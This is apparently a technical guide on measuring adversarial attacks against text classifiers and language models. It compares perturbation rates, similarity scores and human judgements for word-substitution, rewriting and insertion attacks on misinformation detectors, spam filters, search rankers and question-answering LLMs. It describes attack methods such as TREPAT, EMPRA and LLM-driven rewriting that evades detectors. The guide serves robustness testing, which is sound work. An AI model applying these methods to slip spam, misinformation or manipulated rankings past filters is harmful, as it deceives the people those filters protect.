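Li and colleagues derive a formula for the average rate of an attack that substitutes greedily and then prunes. The text has T tokens, and the attack may change at most Z of them. P is the number it has changed when the label flips, and Y is the share of those changes that pruning keeps. The perturbation rate is then

ρ = (P × Y) / T

The detector classifies the original text correctly, so at least one change has to remain. No more than Z can remain, which gives

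1/T ≤ ρ ≤ Z/T

To find the average, Li and colleagues assume that P and Y each follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on the middle of its range. P then averages (Z + 1)/2, or about half the budget, and Y averages 1/2. The average of their product is

E[P × Y] = E[P] × E[Y] + Cov(P, Y)

where Cov(P, Y) is the covariance, which is positive when texts that need more changes also keep a larger share of them. If the dependence between P and Y is weak, this term is close to zero, and

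E[ρ] ≈ (Z + 1)/(4T) ≈ Z/(4T)

For a 200-token document with a limit of 40 changes, the rate lies between 0.5% and 20% and averages about 5%.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, Z was 30% of T, so the formula predicts 7.5%. They measured 7.26% and present the close match as support for the analysis. Their results without pruning suggest that the match is partly luck. The unpruned attack changed 11.28% of the tokens, which is 38% of the budget instead of the half that the formula assumes. Pruning then kept 64% of those changes (7.26/11.28), again instead of half. The two errors nearly cancel, since 0.38 × 0.64 is 0.24, close to the formula's 0.25.

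The assumptions will fail against some detectors. Against a robust one, the attack uses most of its budget and most changes turn out to be necessary, so the rate approaches Z/T. Against a weak one, a single change may be enough. The estimate is also wrong if P and Y are correlated. Suppose that, in a set of 200-token documents, half need 8 changes and pruning keeps a quarter of them, while the other half need 32 and pruning keeps three-quarters. P averages 20 and Y averages 0.5, as the formula assumes for Z = 40. But the attack leaves an average of 13 changes (2 in the easy documents and 24 in the hard ones), so the rate is 6.5% instead of 5%.

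The formula also fails on short texts. For a 10-word sentence with a limit of two changes, Z/(4T) is 5%, or half a word, but the minimum change is one word, or 10%. The estimate is too low whenever Z is less than 4. For an attack without pruning, the same assumptions give about Z/(2T), or 10% for the 200-token document.

A tester can use the formula to roughly check a cap for long documents. If the average rate is close to Z/T, the cap is probably causing some of the failures, and a run with a looser cap will show how many. If the average rate is far below Z/(4T), the cap has little effect.

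### Fewer changes and text quality

Yu and colleagues compared five attacks on a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews, with a limit of 2,000 queries per text. GA is Alzantot's genetic attack. HLBB is an earlier attack that, like TextHoaxer and TextHacker, uses only the classifier's predicted labels. The grammar figures give the average increase in errors detected by LanguageTool.

| Attack | Words changed | USE similarity | Grammar error increase | Success rate |
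|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextHacker | 3.4% | 82.3% | 0.4% | 81.5% |
| PSO | 3.7% | 81.8% | 0.7% | 60.3% |
| HLBB | 4.8% | 84.9% | 0.6% | 77.0% |
| GA | 5.0% | 79.3% | 0.9% | 50.9% |
| TextHoaxer | 5.1% | 85.8% | 0.6% | 78.8% |

TextHacker changed the fewest words and added the fewest grammar errors, but HLBB and TextHoaxer scored higher on similarity. The share of words changed doesn't determine similarity on its own, since GA and TextHoaxer changed almost the same share, but GA had the lowest similarity in the table and TextHoaxer had the highest.

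The difference comes from what each attack optimises. TextHacker scores a successful text only by the share of words left unchanged, so a close synonym and a distant one score the same. HLBB and TextHoaxer guide their search with USE similarity and then do well on that measure. Yu and colleagues point this out and argue that similarity shouldn't be the only measure of quality. The same objection applies to the lead that their own attack, TextHacker, has on the perturbation rate, because it optimises that rate directly.

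Human readers rated TextHacker's texts best in a small study. Twenty volunteers read 20 MR reviews, each altered by the three label-only attacks. They gave the original label to 84.5% of TextHacker's versions, 81.5% of TextHoaxer's and 79.0% of HLBB's. On a scale from 1 (very similar to the original) to 5 (very different), the average ratings were 1.9, 2.1 and 2.4. TextHacker has a lower perturbation rate elsewhere, but not on MR, where it changed 11.4% of the words in the full test, the same as HLBB and slightly more than TextHoaxer's 11.1%. Changing fewer words therefore probably doesn't explain its better scores, and with only 20 reviews, the small differences could also be due to chance.

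Changing fewer words doesn't guarantee better text. In a news report about a phone virus, TextHacker changed four words, while HLBB and TextHoaxer changed five each. But one of TextHacker's changes turned the opening question, "Skulls on your symbian phone?", into the nonsensical "Frantz on your symbian phone?". In a film review, HLBB and TextHoaxer replaced "heroine" with "smack", an apparent mix-up with "heroin".

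Ye and colleagues compared text quality more fairly by starting all six attacks in their test from the same randomly altered texts. Every attack therefore had the same successes, so none could look better by succeeding only on easy texts. With 1,000 queries per text, TextHoaxer changed 11.9% of the words in MR reviews, while HLBB changed 14.5%. TextHoaxer also scored higher on similarity (67.3% against 62.5%), and it beat HLBB on both measures on all eight datasets. People also ranked the six attacks' versions of 20 texts from four of the datasets by similarity in meaning. TextHoaxer and HLBB tied with an average rank of 3.39, and the worst attack averaged 3.67, so the readers saw little difference between the attacks.

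Large differences in the share of text changed are more informative than small ones. Li and colleagues tested nine attacks on the same detector of machine-written text, with rates from 4.7% to 38%. Similarity fell steeply as the rate rose, with a correlation of about −0.93, but among the five attacks that changed less than 8% of the text, the correlation was only about −0.35. Li and colleagues' own attack changed more of the text than PWWS did (7.26% against 4.71%), yet had slightly higher similarity and a slightly smaller rise in perplexity. An attack that changes 30% of a text will probably damage it more than one that changes 5%, but a difference between 5% and 7% is a poor reason to choose one attack over another.

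### Adding and removing words

Substitution attacks can only replace words, even where deleting or adding one would do less damage. At each step, *Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023) randomly chooses whether to insert, remove or substitute a word. It then picks a position, favouring words whose deletion most lowers the victim model's score for the correct label. New words come from a masked language model and, for substitutions, also from the original word's nearest neighbours among word vectors.

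The attack then uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule to decide whether to keep the new version. A version that lowers the victim's confidence in the correct label or stays closer to the original in meaning is more likely to be kept, but the attack sometimes accepts a worse one, which helps it avoid getting stuck. Once the victim's confidence is low enough, lowering it further makes no difference, and only similarity counts. Finally, the attack chooses the successful version with the fewest changes.

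Ni and colleagues varied the probability of substitution in attacks on a news classifier and divided the remaining probability equally between insertion and removal. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 25% of the words and kept USE similarity above 0.5.

| Probability of substitution | Success rate | Words changed | USE similarity | Perplexity | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
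| 0.0 | 69.1% | 16.3% | 0.741 | 231 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 78.1% | 15.3% | 0.752 | 201 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 94.1% | 15.1% | 0.777 | 179 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 93.1% | 10.3% | 0.822 | 133 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 91.1% | 12.3% | 0.840 | 112 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 87.0% | 14.3% | 0.833 | 110 | 0.12 |

They recommend 0.6, which has the lowest perturbation rate and nearly the highest success rate. Some insertions and removals evidently help, since substitution alone changed more words and succeeded less often. But at 0.8, the attack changed more words than at 0.6, yet the text was more fluent and closer in meaning to the original. A tester who cares mainly about quality could reasonably choose 0.8 and accept a success rate two points lower. The table covers only one dataset and one victim model, so the best setting may differ elsewhere.

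Insertions and removals also complicate the count. The usual formula counts the positions where the original and altered texts differ. If an attack adds one word at the beginning, every later word moves by one place, and nearly the whole text counts as changed. Ni and colleagues avoid this by counting each insertion, removal or substitution as one change.

### How the query budget affects the rate

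Attacks that start from a heavily altered text use their queries to restore original words, so a larger query budget lowers the share of words changed. Ye and colleagues saw this share fall for TextHoaxer as they raised the limit from 100 to 1,000 queries per text. If the tester also caps the share of words changed, a small query budget reduces the success rate, because the attack may run out of queries before it has restored enough words.

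Attacks that start from the original text, such as TextFooler, use many of their queries to decide which words to change. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) aims to rank the words with fewer queries. Its attack takes part of the ranking from a separate model, which requires no queries to the victim model. For the rest, it groups nearly identical altered texts and queries the victim with one from each group. The table shows results against BERT on IMDB reviews, all using PWWS's search space.

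| Ranking method | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90.5% | 13.3% | 508 |
| Separate model only | 94.0% | 9.3% | 851 |
| Grouping only | 95.3% | 8.0% | 695 |
| Both | 96.4% | 7.5% | 563 |
| PWWS's own ranking | 97.5% | 5.2% | 1,584 |

Compared with random order, the combined ranking used 11% more queries and changed just over half as many words. PWWS's more thorough ranking changed even fewer words but needed nearly three times as many queries. But more queries don't always mean fewer changes. In TextFooler's search space, Maheshwary and colleagues' attack changed 6.9% of the words with 750 queries, while TextFooler changed 9.0% with 1,130.

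A tight query budget can also make an attack seem to need fewer changes than it does. Yu and colleagues ran GA on IMDB reviews with a limit of 2,000 queries per text and two sizes for the pool of altered texts it maintains. With four texts in the pool, GA succeeded on 88.2% of reviews and changed 9.4% of the words. With 30, it succeeded on 35.5% and changed 3.4%. The share of words changed is averaged over successful attacks only. A larger pool uses more queries per round, so GA probably ran out of queries before it could make many changes and succeeded mainly on reviews that needed few.

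### Report the distribution

An average rate can hide what happened to individual documents. Suppose an attack changes two words in each of fifty 10-word sentences and four words in each of fifty 200-word reviews. The rates are 20% for the sentences and 2% for the reviews, so the average is 11%, which isn't close to the rate for any document. Dividing all the changed words by all the words gives 300/10,500, or 2.9%. Both calculations are legitimate, so a reader who sees only "the average perturbation rate" can't tell which one the tester used.

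A limit on changes also needs a stated unit. *Breaking the Reviewer* reports a "modification rate" that divides character changes by the average length of the original and altered sentences, counting only sentences that the attack changed. TextFooler and BERT-Attack scored roughly 7% to 14% on this measure, but the share of the whole paper they changed could be much lower. An attack that rewrites sentences scored over 130%, whereas the share of words replaced can't exceed 100%.

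A useful report sorts the documents by length, for example up to 20 words, 21 to 100, and over 100, and gives the following for each group:

- the number of texts attacked and the success rate;
- the median perturbation rate and the 90th percentile, which is the rate that only one successful text in ten exceeds;
- the median number of words changed, because 10% can mean one word or twenty;
- the cap and the query budget, with the share of attacks that failed because they reached either one.

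The report should also say whether it counts words, tokens or characters, and how it treats insertions and deletions. The 90th percentile matters because a low average can hide a group of heavily altered texts, which readers find more suspicious. For the same reason, the sample for the human check should include some of the most heavily altered texts.

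## Judge attacks that add or rewrite whole sentences

A language model can turn "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". The rewrite replaces six of the eleven words, a perturbation rate of 55%, but keeps the meaning. Changing "Sleipnir has eight legs" to "Sleipnir has six legs" replaces only one of four words but contradicts the original. Both examples come from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024).

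In word-swapping attacks, a high perturbation rate is a sign of clumsy text, because each swap may introduce a bad synonym. A language model that rewrites a sentence composes it as a whole, so it can change nearly every word and keep the text fluent. The greater risk is that the rewrite drops, softens or invents something, which the perturbation rate doesn't measure.

### How a rewriting attack works

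Most rewriting attacks follow the same outline.

1. Ask a language model for several rephrasings of the text, or of one sentence in it.
2. Discard any that fail a check on meaning.
3. Submit the rest to the victim model.
4. If any of them changes the victim's answer, keep the one closest in meaning to the original. If none does, start again from the most promising version or tell the language model what went wrong.

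Many attacks stop at the first altered text that succeeds instead of looking for the successful one closest to the original. This saves queries, but a tester who wants to know how good the altered texts can be should let the attack use its whole query budget.

TREPAT, Przybyła and colleagues' attack, adds a stage between steps 1 and 3. It splits a document into sentences and long phrases, because small language models tend to leave things out when they rephrase longer passages. The language model writes five rephrasings of each fragment. These usually contain more changes than the attack needs, so TREPAT breaks the differences between each rephrasing and the original into small edits, such as "rise of" to "surge in". It discards edits that only add or only delete words, and edits that cover more than a third of the document. It then tries the remaining edits one at a time, keeps the five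 versions that most reduce the victim's confidence in its original answer, and adds further edits to those until the label flips.

The attack needs the victim model's confidence score, which users of a real platform don't normally see. Przybyła and colleagues chose this design so that companies could test their own filters with the tool but attackers couldn't use it directly.

### Results on misinformation detectors

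The team attacked classifiers for four tasks: recognising propaganda, checking a claim against evidence, detecting rumours in Twitter threads and identifying extremely partisan news articles. Each attack could send at most 50 queries per text, since social media sites are thought to accept 10 to 100 posts a day from one user. The table shows the results against BERT. "Whole rephrasings" is a simpler version of TREPAT that does not separate the edits. Semantic similarity is the BLEURT score, character similarity comes from edit distance, and both cover only successful attacks.

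| Task and average length | Attack | Success rate | Semantic similarity | Character similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, 24 words | BERT-Attack | 34.6% | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| | Whole rephrasings | 56.3% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| | Small edits | 38.7% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Fact-checking, 41 words | BERT-Attack | 30.9% | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| | Whole rephrasings | 64.4% | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| | Small edits | 44.4% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
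| Rumours, 320 words | BERT-Attack | 5.3% | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| | Whole rephrasings | 17.1% | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| | Small edits | 14.2% | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Partisan news, 709 words | BERT-Attack | 0% | – | – |
| | Whole rephrasings | 30.0% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| | Small edits | 18.5% | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Whole rephrasings succeeded most often on every task. Splitting them into small edits lowered the success rate but raised similarity to the original text. This trade-off was steepest on the short propaganda fragments, where whole rephrasings changed more than half the characters. Against a larger victim, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, they succeeded on 74.8% of these fragments, but semantic similarity fell to 0.41, so some of the successful rephrasings probably lost the original meaning.

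BERT-Attack failed on news articles because of the query limit. Like TextFooler, it begins by deleting each word in turn, so a 709-word article uses up the 50 queries before the attack has changed anything. A variant that picks words at random succeeded on 11.0% of the articles. With 250 queries per text, a different word-substitution attack did better overall than TREPAT, so the ranking applies only to tight query limits.

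In the news articles, unchanged sentences keep the similarity scores high, so a tester should compare each rewritten sentence with its original, with enough context to understand both. The two similarity measures also ranked the attacks differently on the rumour threads, where BERT-Attack preserved more of the characters than whole rephrasings did but got lower BLEURT scores.

Two linguists compared 350 pairs of altered texts, each with one version from TREPAT and one from the strongest competing attack. When they had a preference, they thought TREPAT preserved the meaning better in 64% of pairs for propaganda, 66% for fact-checking, 69% for rumours and 75% for news articles. The results for naturalness were closer, and in fact-checking they preferred the competitor 60% of the time. On texts both linguists judged, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness.

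These figures show which attack did less damage, but not how many of its texts were acceptable. The linguists could prefer one version even when both were bad, and the guidelines encouraged them to choose even if the difference was small. The linguists also didn't label the altered texts, so the valid success rate is unknown.

In one published example, the claim to check is that the American footballer Colin Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers, and the original evidence is that the team selected him in the 2011 draft. TREPAT rewrites the evidence so that it states twice that he "was selected by the 2011 NFL draft" and no longer names the team. Przybyła and colleagues present this as a case of unnatural repetition, but the rewrite also removes the evidence that links him to the team, so a fact-checking model could be right to change its answer.

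### When the rewrite removes the offence

*From Insight to Exploit* gives several language models separate roles. One explains why the victim model classified a text as, for example, spam or hate speech. A second turns that explanation into instructions, and a third follows them to rewrite the text. A fourth scores the rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the rewrite fails to fool the victim or scores too low, the models try again, for up to eight rounds. In the main experiments, copies of one model filled all these roles and also served as the victim.

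The table shows the success rates on texts that the victim had first classified correctly.

| Texts | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 61.3% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 100.0% |

The highest success rates are the least convincing. In one published example, the third model was told to keep the meaning of an offensive tweet but remove anything hateful or offensive. Those demands conflict if the insult is the writer's point. The rewrite replaced a derogatory word for a woman with "this person", and the victim model could reasonably accept the result. Similarly, a false statement that a congressman "is responsible for" a loan guarantee was weakened to say he "supported" it. The paper acknowledges that altered hate speech and toxic comments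 often seemed less aggressive, and that some rewritten news contained invented scenarios.

Only a language model systematically checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, and there was no human study. The check was unreliable with Llama, which gave high scores to some rewrites that kept only fragments of the original text. Llama's altered tweets had an average cosine similarity of just 0.10 to the originals, but it scored them 7.7 out of 10 on average.

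The spam results are more believable because a spam message can serve the same purpose in completely different words. One text message announced important customer service news and asked people to call a number. The rewrite invented a billing update and a subscription that had started in February, but it kept the phone number, so a recipient who believes the message will still call the spammer.

In other cases, the rewriting model replaced phone numbers, links or email addresses with placeholders. The paper points out that a spammer could put them back by hand. But the filter may rely on those details to detect spam, so a tester should restore them and query the filter again before counting a success.

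Standard automatic measures help little in judging these attacks. The subscription message has a BERTScore of 0.83, lower than the 0.96 for two sentences that call the same project "a complete success" and "a complete failure". A perplexity filter set to flag at most 1% of ordinary texts missed at least 95% of those that GPT-4o had rewritten.

### Rewritten questions and unsupported answers

Rewriting attacks can also target question-answering models. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) attacked ten language models that had to answer from documents supplied with the question. The attacks changed only the question. An attack succeeded if the model's answer to the original question was faithful to the documents, its answer to the new question was not, and the two questions meant the same thing.

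Sharma and colleagues judged the last condition by two-way entailment, which requires each question to follow from the other. This test is stricter than a similarity score, because a question that adds or drops a condition should fail. A language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, applied the test and also judged whether the answers were faithful.

One of the attacks, PAIR, uses the same kind of test to guide its search. A language model proposes questions and tries to increase the reward

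R = S_hall − λ(1 − S_eq)

where S_hall measures how unfaithful the victim's answer is and S_eq is 1 if the questions are equivalent and 0 if they are not. The large weight λ makes a change of meaning costly. The other attack on the closed models, SECA, keeps only the rewrites that pass an equivalence check and picks from them the ones that produce the worst answers. The table gives the range of success rates for the two attacks.

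| Documents | GPT-5 (nano, mini and chat) and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial filings (FailSafeQA) | 15–25% | 12–51% |
| General topics (ANAH-v2) | 10–24% | 18–40% |
| Deliberately false passages (FaithEval) | 35–70% | 42–57% |

The five open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, were vulnerable to the same kinds of rewriting, with success rates from 4% to 61%. Sharma and colleagues tested mostly small, fast models and leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way. They say each test used 100 questions, but every accuracy they report for the closed models under attack is a multiple of 2%, which suggests samples of 50. If so, a ten-point difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

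An unfaithful answer isn't always false. In about 23% of the successful attacks on closed models, the victim model declined to answer, hedged or said it lacked information. Success rates are highest on deliberately false passages, where a faithful answer repeats the passage's mistake. One such passage states that a facial tumour disease in Tasmanian devils is not infectious. After the attack, MiniMax correctly called it a cancer that spreads by contact, and the test counted this as a failure.

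The rewritten question in that case also matched the original poorly. It asked for a "specific, modern biological classification", while the original asked for the best description of the disease. The new wording encourages the model to use knowledge from outside the passage, but the equivalence judge accepted it. PAIR's instructions make such cases more likely because they suggest changing the question by introducing ambiguity and subtle hints.

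Two human annotators checked the judge on 150 examples. Of the rewrites it labeled equivalent, one annotator agreed on 82% and the other on 89%. The error rate could be higher among successful attacks, because the search may favor rewrites that the judge wrongly labels equivalent.

The results depended heavily on the equivalence test. In a small trial on the deliberately false passages, a word-substitution attack called GCG appeared to succeed on 80% to 100% of questions before the test was applied, but on only 0% to 20% afterward. Judging by the fractions, each setting had only about 15 questions, but the gap is too large to be explained by sample size.

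### Adding a sentence

An attack that adds text leaves every original word in place, so similarity scores are high almost automatically. The tester still has to check whether the addition changes the correct answer.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019), in *T3*, added a sentence to restaurant and shop reviews, or to a paragraph that a model reads to answer a question. For a review, the attack starts from one of the review's own sentences. For a question, it starts from a statement containing a wrong answer. "Who ended the series in 1989?" becomes "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989", for example. An encoder turns this starting sentence into a vector z, and the attack looks for a change z* that minimises

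‖z*‖ + c × f(z + z*)

The first term keeps the change small. The function f falls as the victim model gets closer to the attacker's chosen wrong answer, and c sets how much weight f gets. A decoder then turns the altered vector back into a sentence, following the grammatical structure of the starting sentence. The sentence-level version of T3 changes one vector for the whole sentence, while the word-level version changes a vector for each word. Both versions need access to the victim model's internals, although the sentences they produced also fooled some other models.

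In 600 paired comparisons, people more often judged the sentence-level text to be better written, giving it 65.7% of the votes for reviews and 69.5% for questions. But the sentence-level attack succeeded less often. Wang and colleagues say that its targeted success rate against SAM, an older type of review classifier, was 20% lower than the word-level version's 95.6%. They don't say whether they mean percentage points, which would give 75.6%, or a relative fall, which would give 76.5%, but the difference here is negligible.

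The distinction matters more for question answering. Against BERT, the sentence-level version produced the wrong answer the attacker wanted 32.1% of the time, compared with 43.4% for the word-level version. Against BiDAF, an older model, the rates were 53.3% and 71.2%. The sentence-level rate was 11 points lower against BERT and 18 points lower against BiDAF, or about a quarter lower in both cases.

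Winning a comparison doesn't make the text fluent. One of the sentence-level additions reads "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988".

The additions also affected people, whose accuracy on the reviews fell from 95% to 82% with either version of T3. On the questions, the score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 91.0 to 81.8 with the sentence-level version and 82.9 with the word-level one. Wang and colleagues describe human performance as barely affected, which understates a 13-point drop. They show that most of the wrong answers people gave were not the planted ones, and they attribute part of the drop to random tie-breaking between readers. Settling ties in favour of the correct answer raised the word-level score from 82.9 to 89.2, but a fair comparison would apply the same rule to the original paragraphs.

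To prevent contradictions, T3 requires the added sentence to share no words with the sentence containing the answer. This is a weak safeguard, since "the show ended in spring" and "that programme survived until winter" share no words but disagree. A reader or a language model should check for contradiction directly.

Very short additions can work too. SRA, one of five attacks that Sharma and colleagues tested, appends at most three tokens to a question, and it had the highest success rate in 12 of 15 tests on open models. When it added the letter "A" after a question about the cause of an earthquake, Llama-3.2-1B treated the question as multiple choice, generated answer options and picked a wrong one. The stray letter hardly changes what a person would understand, so this is a fair test of robustness to typing errors, even though the question looks slightly unnatural.

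The success rate also depends on where the sentence is added. When Wang and colleagues tried T3's word-level sentences on a second BERT review classifier, the targeted success rate was 82.0% with the sentence at the start, 67.8% in the middle and 73.9% at the end. Comparisons between insertion attacks should therefore use the same position.

### Adding text to climb the search results

In search, the attacker wants a document to rank higher for a particular query. Earlier spammers repeated the query's words throughout a page, but spam filters came to detect this. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) presents a subtler attack on ranking models that compare meanings. It takes sentences from the document and repeatedly shifts their embeddings towards those of the query and the top-ranked document, while limiting how far the meaning can change. It then converts the shifted embeddings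 back into text and inserts that text where it fits the document.

The attack moved almost 96% of documents ranked between 51 and 100 into the top ten, and 65% of those ranked between 996 and 1,000. Bigdeli and colleagues report that the altered documents are fluent and that neither people nor automatic checks readily detect the changes.

The added text may make the document more relevant by supplying information that answers the query, in which case the ranking model should move the document up. To rule this out, assessors should grade how relevant the original and altered documents are to the query, without knowing which is which. A rise in rank is clearly a mistake only if relevance stayed the same or fell.

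How far a document rises in rank also matters. Bigdeli and colleagues' formal definition counts any improvement in rank, but moving from 90th to 89th place brings a document almost no extra readers. An average would hide whether the largest gains come from additions that readers would notice, so a tester can plot each document's gain in rank against readers' ratings of its naturalness.

### Which measures to use

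| Measure | Rewritten text | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' label, answer or relevance grade | essential | essential |
| Checklist of facts that must survive | best way to find lost, softened or invented content | shows whether the addition contradicts any of them |
| Two-way entailment | suitable, if people have checked the judge | too strict, because any new information fails; test for contradiction instead |
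| Similarity score for the whole text | misleads: good rewrites can score below reversed meanings | misleads: the untouched original keeps the score high |
| Perplexity and grammar checks | detect clumsy wording but not altered meaning | useful on the added sentence, diluted over the whole text |
| Perturbation rate and edit distance | mislead: faithful rewrites may change most words | show only how much text the attack added |
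| Readers' suspicion | useful if the attacker needs trust | useful, with the addition in its place |

The tester should write the checklist before running the attack, so that the altered texts don't influence what counts as essential. For spam, it might list the offer and the contact details; for a hateful post, the target and the insult; and for a fact-checking task, the claim and each piece of relevant evidence. A reader or language model then marks each item as present, weakened, missing or contradicted. This takes longer than giving one similarity score, but it shows which parts of the message changed.

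If a language model does the marking, it should not be the model that wrote the rewrites, which may repeat its own misreadings.

Insertion attacks also need a control. The tester can add a harmless sentence of the same length in the same position and measure how often the victim model and the readers change their answers. Wang and colleagues suspected that longer paragraphs alone made their readers less accurate. This control would have shown how much of the 13-point drop came from the extra length.

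## Compare attacks that differ in both success and quality

Suppose attack A fools the victim model on 90% of texts but often damages their meaning, while attack B fools it on 60% and keeps the texts close to the originals. Giving both attacks the same constraints makes the comparison fairer, but their altered texts can still differ in quality. A tester can multiply success rate by quality to get a single score. Another option is to keep the measures separate and discard only attacks that are worse on every measure. A third is to count a success only when people accept the altered text.

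### One combined score

BODEGA is a benchmark for attacks on misinformation detectors, and TREPAT's developers used its four tasks. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, designed it to avoid fixing a minimum similarity, because they saw no clear way to choose one that suits every task. Each altered text instead receives

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

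Confusion is 1 if the victim's decision changes and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity is the BLEURT score, averaged over matching sentences in longer texts. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. An attack's overall score is the average over all texts, including failures, which score 0.

If attack A has a success rate of 0.9 and its successful texts each have a semantic similarity of 0.6 and a character similarity of 0.8, its score is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43. If attack B has a success rate of 0.6 and its successful texts each have similarities of 0.85 and 0.95, its score is 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.48. B scores higher although it succeeds less often.

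That result depends on a trade-off between similarity and success that nobody chose. An extra 0.01 of semantic similarity adds as much to the score as 1.5 percentage points of success for attack A, but only as much as 0.7 points for attack B. The ranking also depends on including the character score, without which A would win by 0.54 to 0.51. Przybyła and colleagues suggest weighting the factors differently for each kind of text, but finding the right weights would require a study of which changes people accept.

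The character score penalises rewriting even when the meaning survives. A perfect paraphrase loses as many points on it as a poor one with the same wording changes. On propaganda fragments, TREPAT's whole rephrasings changed BERT's decision more often than BERT-Attack did (56% against 35%), but their overall score was lower (0.16 against 0.23). Without the character score, their overall score would be higher, at about 0.30 against 0.25.

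A small edit that changes the meaning can score very well. Przybyła and colleagues inspected the 20 highest-scoring examples from each of the four tasks in BERT-Attack's run against BiLSTM, a small, older model. They judged that 14 of the 80 changed the meaning so much that the original label might no longer apply. In one, the evidence described a 1986 film and the attack changed "1986" to "1987" in the claim about it, so the fact-checking model was right to change its answer.

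A combined score is also easy to misread. The BODEGA paper says that DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack, works in 25% of cases on hyperpartisan news, but in the results 0.25 is the attack's BODEGA score, and the attack changed 33% of decisions. The confusion score isn't quite an attack success rate, because in the benchmark's untargeted tests it covers all texts and counts any changed decision, even from wrong to right. The success rates given earlier for TREPAT are confusion scores of this kind.

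### What BODEGA has measured

In the original tests, Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks on BiLSTM, BERT and two versions of Google's Gemma language model. Averaged over these four models, BERT-Attack scored highest on fact-checking (0.57), hyperpartisan news (0.56) and rumours (0.25), and Alzantot's genetic attack scored highest on propaganda (0.49). Rumour threads were probably harder to attack because they contain many posts, each with some clue to the story's credibility.

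The table gives the best attack's score against each victim. The first number in each cell is for untargeted attacks. The second is for targeted attacks, which start from non-credible texts that the victim classified correctly and try to make them pass as credible.

| Victim | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.32 / 0.62 |
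| BERT | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.20 / 0.39 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.41 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 0.45 / 0.31 | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.21 / 0.44 |

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer, larger models are often easier to attack than BERT, by up to 27%. That figure is the relative difference between combined scores of 0.52 and 0.41 in the targeted fact-checking tests, so it doesn't measure success alone. In targeted attacks, the larger Gemma model was more vulnerable than BERT on three of the four tasks. In untargeted attacks, it was clearly more vulnerable only on fact-checking, and was less vulnerable than BERT on news and propaganda. BiLSTM, the smallest model, was the easiest to attack in every test. The team trained the Gemma models with a method that needs fewer computing resources than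 the one used for BERT, which may have affected the comparison.

Later evidence on whether larger models are more robust is mixed. When TREPAT was used against the same four models with at most 50 queries per text, the larger ones were again not necessarily more robust. But *SEP-Attack* succeeded less often against three language models than against BERT. All the models attacked are well behind current ones.

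*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest set of new BODEGA results, from a 2024 competition with results from six teams. The competition added tweets about COVID-19 and a third victim, a RoBERTa model trained to resist attacks. OpenFact came first with an average score of 0.75 over all tests, compared with 0.43 for BERT-Attack. The score does not count queries, and some teams used a great many. TextTrojaners, in second place with 0.71, needed over 15,000 queries per text to attack RoBERTa on rumours.

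The organisers then took 100 successful examples from each team's attacks on RoBERTa in the fact-checking task and had people compare them with the originals. The last column is the share of decisions changed multiplied by the share of examples that kept their meaning.

| Team | Main type of change | BODEGA score | Decisions changed | Meaning kept | Changed the decision and kept the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
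| TextTrojaners | replaced and deleted words | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | replaced words | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | look-alike characters and split words | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | replaced words | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | look-alike characters and replaced words | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | look-alike characters | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

People ranked the teams in almost the opposite order from BODEGA. The two teams with the highest BODEGA scores usually destroyed the meaning, often by changing a name, date or place that the claim depended on.

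TextTrojaners' result also shows that an attack that optimises the measure used to judge it can still change a text's meaning or produce nonsense. Three members of the team describe an extended version of their attack, BeamAttack, in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025). It takes replacements from a masked language model, collects several texts that fool the victim and returns the one with the highest score on BLEURT, which BODEGA also uses to measure meaning. They chose its settings to raise the BODEGA score. In one output, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". People judged that 63% of the team's examples in the competition had changed the meaning and that 30% made no sense.

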